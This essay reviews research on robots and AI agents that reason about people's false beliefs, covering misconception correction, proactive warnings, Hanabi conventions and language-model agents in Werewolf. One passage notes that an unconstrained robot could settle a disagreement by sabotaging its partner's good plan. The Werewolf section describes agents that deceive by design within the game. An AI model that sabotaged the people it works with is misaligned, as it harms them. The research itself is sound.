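If a person acts on a false belief, a robot can correct the belief or make it true. *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2022) illustrates this with a search-and-rescue team. Bob needs a medical kit and thinks it is in room A, but a robot called Alice knows it is in room B. She can tell him that the kit isn't in room A, which takes one message. Or she can go to room B, pick up the kit, carry it to room A and put it down, which takes four actions but lets Bob carry on with his plan.

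Alice can also keep others from misinterpreting what Bob does. A third teammate, Mary, thinks Bob knows that the kit is in room B. If she saw him walk into room A, she might think he had taken a wrong turn. Alice can tell her in advance what Bob believes.

The method uses planning software to resolve disagreements about whether a plan will work. The designer has to specify which solutions are acceptable. Otherwise, if Alice has a good plan that Bob doubts, she could end the disagreement by ruining the plan.

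In tests across several kinds of task, the software chose to communicate in 74 per cent of problems. Shvo and colleagues attribute this partly to their task design, in which telling someone something usually took a single action. Computing time rose quickly when the software had to reason about beliefs about beliefs. In the search-and-rescue task, it took about 2 seconds when Alice had to consider only what Bob believed, and about 26 minutes with five agents and five levels of belief.

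The researchers also gave 40 people partly false information, such as the wrong location for a supply tent, and asked them to plan. None produced a workable plan until a virtual assistant gave them a message based on the method, after which all 40 did. In another scenario, the share who correctly predicted a teammate's plan rose from 5 to 95 per cent. The researchers had planted the false beliefs and told the software what they were. The study shows that a well-chosen message can correct a false belief, but it didn't test whether the assistant could tell a false belief from a slip.

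### Speaking up before the mistake

A robot that knows about a person's false belief early enough can prevent the resulting mistake. In *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, Bolander and Grosinger (2026) work out when the robot should speak. In their example, Hanna is about to have coffee. She thinks a dispenser on the table contains sugar, but her robot, Rob, knows it contains salt. She also thinks the blue car parked behind her house is red. Rob should probably tell her about the salt, but the colour of the car may never matter.

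To make this decision, Rob has to separate what Hanna expects now from what she will believe later. She expects sweet coffee, but once she takes a sip, she will know it is salty. If Rob modeled only her beliefs after the sip, he would find no mistake to prevent.

Bolander and Grosinger therefore record two things about each future outcome: how plausible Hanna finds it in advance, and which other outcomes she still won't be able to tell apart from it once it happens. She expects whatever is true in the outcomes she finds most plausible in advance. Once an outcome happens, she will believe whatever is true in the most plausible of the outcomes she can't tell apart from the real one.

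Let U be something undesirable, such as Hanna being disgusted by her drink. An announcement is relevant if it meets three conditions:

- U is not true now.
- After the coming actions, U will be true, although Hanna expects that it won't be.
- If Rob makes the announcement first and the same actions still lead to U, Hanna will expect U.

The last condition means that Hanna is no longer caught by surprise and can change her plan. Rob doesn't control what she does next.

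The best time for Rob to speak depends on what she can still change. If he mentions the salt before she pours, she can look for sugar elsewhere. If he waits until she has poured, she can avoid the taste but has to make another coffee. After she has taken a sip, the warning is no longer relevant.

Speaking too early also has a downside. In a longer example, Hanna's raincoat will fall through a hole in her backpack, which matters if she goes hiking but not if she stays at home. Bolander and Grosinger think Rob should tell her about the hole when she picks up the backpack. By then he knows she is going, and she can still fix the problem at home. On the mountain, the warning would still be relevant, but she would have to go back for the coat.

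They prove that if U concerns facts and not beliefs, Rob can find out in polynomial time whether a relevant announcement exists, and compute one if it does. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But they measure that size after updating the model with all the coming actions, which can make it enormous. Ten actions with two possible outcomes each may multiply the number of worlds by 1,024. The polynomial-time guarantee also doesn't cover finding the shortest relevant announcement.

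Rob already knows what Hanna believes and what she is about to do, so he can recognise her mistake and prevent it without having to interpret a completed action. Someone who only sees her pour salt into her coffee has to work out whether she thought it was sugar, reached for the wrong dispenser or likes salty coffee.

This advantage depends on information Rob may not have, namely Hanna's upcoming actions. Bolander and Grosinger take these actions as given and leave predicting them to future work. They have not yet implemented the method on a robot.

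The definition of a relevant announcement also leaves out slips. Suppose Hanna knows which dispenser contains the salt, but Rob can tell that she is about to reach for it out of habit. She has no false belief about what would happen if she used it, so the second condition fails and no announcement counts as relevant, even though a warning would help her as much as if she had confused the dispensers.

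If Rob speaks after Hanna has poured the salt, he may not need to know why she did it. Saying "That was salt" helps her if she had a false belief or slipped, and does little harm if she wanted salt. Rob has to interpret her action only when different explanations call for different responses, as when the robot had to decide whether to swap the mug for a glass.

### When a partner can't ask: Hanabi

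In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to build five piles, one for each colour, with cards in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to tell another player which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The game ends after a few wrong plays, and players may not ask what a hint meant.

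Experienced players use conventions to give hints extra meaning. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have agreed that a hint about a single card means "you can play this". The red pile contains only a 1. Ann tells Carol which of her cards is red, and Bob, who plays next, can see that it is the red 3. Carol can't play that card yet, so the hint looks like a mistake. But it would make sense if Bob held the red 2. Under a convention known as the finesse, Bob assumes that his newest card is the red 2 and plays it without having seen it.

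Bob is using forward induction when he looks for a plan that would make Ann's odd hint sensible. If she meant it, the team plays both the red 2 and the red 3 after a single hint, but if she misread the table, Bob probably plays the wrong card and uses up one of the team's few allowed mistakes.

Treating a deliberate hint as a slip also hurts the team. If Bob ignores the hint and does something else, Carol will think that her red card is the 2 and wrongly play the 3. When Bob does suspect a slip, he can correct it by using up another hint to tell Carol that the card is a 3.

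How far Bob should trust the convention depends on how often Ann makes mistakes. Suppose he can see neither of the two red 2s in the deck, so that the chance of his newest card being one is about 5 per cent. If Ann always gives the hint when he has the card, and otherwise gives it by mistake with probability s, then

P(she meant it, given the hint) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95s).

This is 84 per cent if s is 1 per cent, 51 per cent if s is 5 per cent, and 34 per cent if s is 10 per cent. The finesse is therefore worth using with a careful partner but risky with a careless one. It is also risky with a newcomer, who may intend the same hint without knowing the convention.

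In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention two approaches to such games. The Bayesian Action Decoder, from 2019, treats other players' actions as evidence about hidden information, much as Bob does. Off-Belief Learning, from 2021, aims to make agents less dependent on brittle conventions. In its basic form, it trains an agent to interpret past actions as if they came from a player with no conventions at all. Bob would then learn from the hint only that Carol's card is red. An accidental hint would no longer make him play an unseen card, but a deliberate finesse would fail. Bob would not need to decide whether Ann meant the hint, because he would ignore its extra meaning either way.

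### Judging odd votes in Werewolf

Gao and colleagues mainly study Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly try to eliminate the others. Nine language-model agents play. Three are werewolves, who know each other and choose a victim each night. The other six are on the good side, including a seer, who can check one player's role each night, and a witch, who has a potion to save a player and a poison to kill one. By day, everyone talks and then votes on whom to expel.

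A separate program estimates what each player should believe about the others' roles, using only what that player could have seen. Every public claim, vote or death shifts these estimates by an amount that depends on the type of event, the role it points to and how credible its source is. The designers set these weights by hand. The result is a belief baseline, with which the researchers can compare a player's actions. They sort departures from it into three kinds:

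- A harmful departure hurts the player's own side, as when a villager ignores a strong suspect without a clear reason.
- A justified departure improves on a weak or incomplete baseline by using something else the player knows.
- A strategic departure serves a hidden purpose, as when a werewolf votes against another werewolf to avoid suspicion.

The researchers ran 1,080 games with one model, deepseek-chat. The agents could see the baseline in 200 of these games but not in another 200 with the same random seeds. With the baseline, the good side won 39 per cent of games, compared with 20.5 per cent without it, and the witch poisoned 4 members of her own side instead of 22.

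It isn't clear that the agents won more often because they used these beliefs. Their actions matched the baseline's top recommendation only about 21 per cent of the time. The good side won more often when only the werewolves saw the baseline (31 per cent) than when only the good side saw it (25 per cent), the opposite of what one would expect if the information helped those who received it. The prompt in the games without the baseline also kept its original structure, with the beliefs removed. Gao and colleagues therefore leave the cause open. When they told agents more firmly to follow the baseline, agreement rose only from 25 to 28 per cent, and the good side did not win more often.

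The three kinds of departure are so far only a proposal. The researchers have not used them to classify departures on a large scale or checked whether different people would classify the same votes the same way. The classification also relies on the players' true roles, which the researchers look up after the game.

Another player would find this sorting much harder during the game. An observer has to know that a voter is a werewolf to recognise their vote as a werewolf's strategy, and the voter's role is what players are trying to find out. The observer may also need to know what the voter saw in private to recognise a justified departure. For example, a seer who has checked the main suspect and found them innocent has a good reason to vote for somebody else, but may not want to reveal it.

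The observer could instead estimate the voter's role and reasons together, but a single departure provides little evidence. When only the good side saw the baseline, players followed its top recommendation 37 per cent of the time. When only the werewolves saw it, they did so 9 per cent of the time, presumably because it often pointed to their own teammates. A villager knows that three of the other eight players are werewolves, so each has an initial 37.5 per cent chance of being one. Even if the villager could see another player's baseline, one departure from it would raise that probability only to about 46 per cent. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different sets of games and cover more than votes.

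The three categories also don't include a separate one for slips, although the games contain a few actions that the players did not choose. When an agent's answer is invalid, the game may replace it with a safe legal action. This happened in 28 of 11,724 decisions in the 200 games where everyone saw the baseline. The researchers' records mark these substitutions, but the other players see only the resulting action. They could ask the player to explain it, as a kitchen robot might, but a werewolf has an incentive to call a deliberate vote a mistake.
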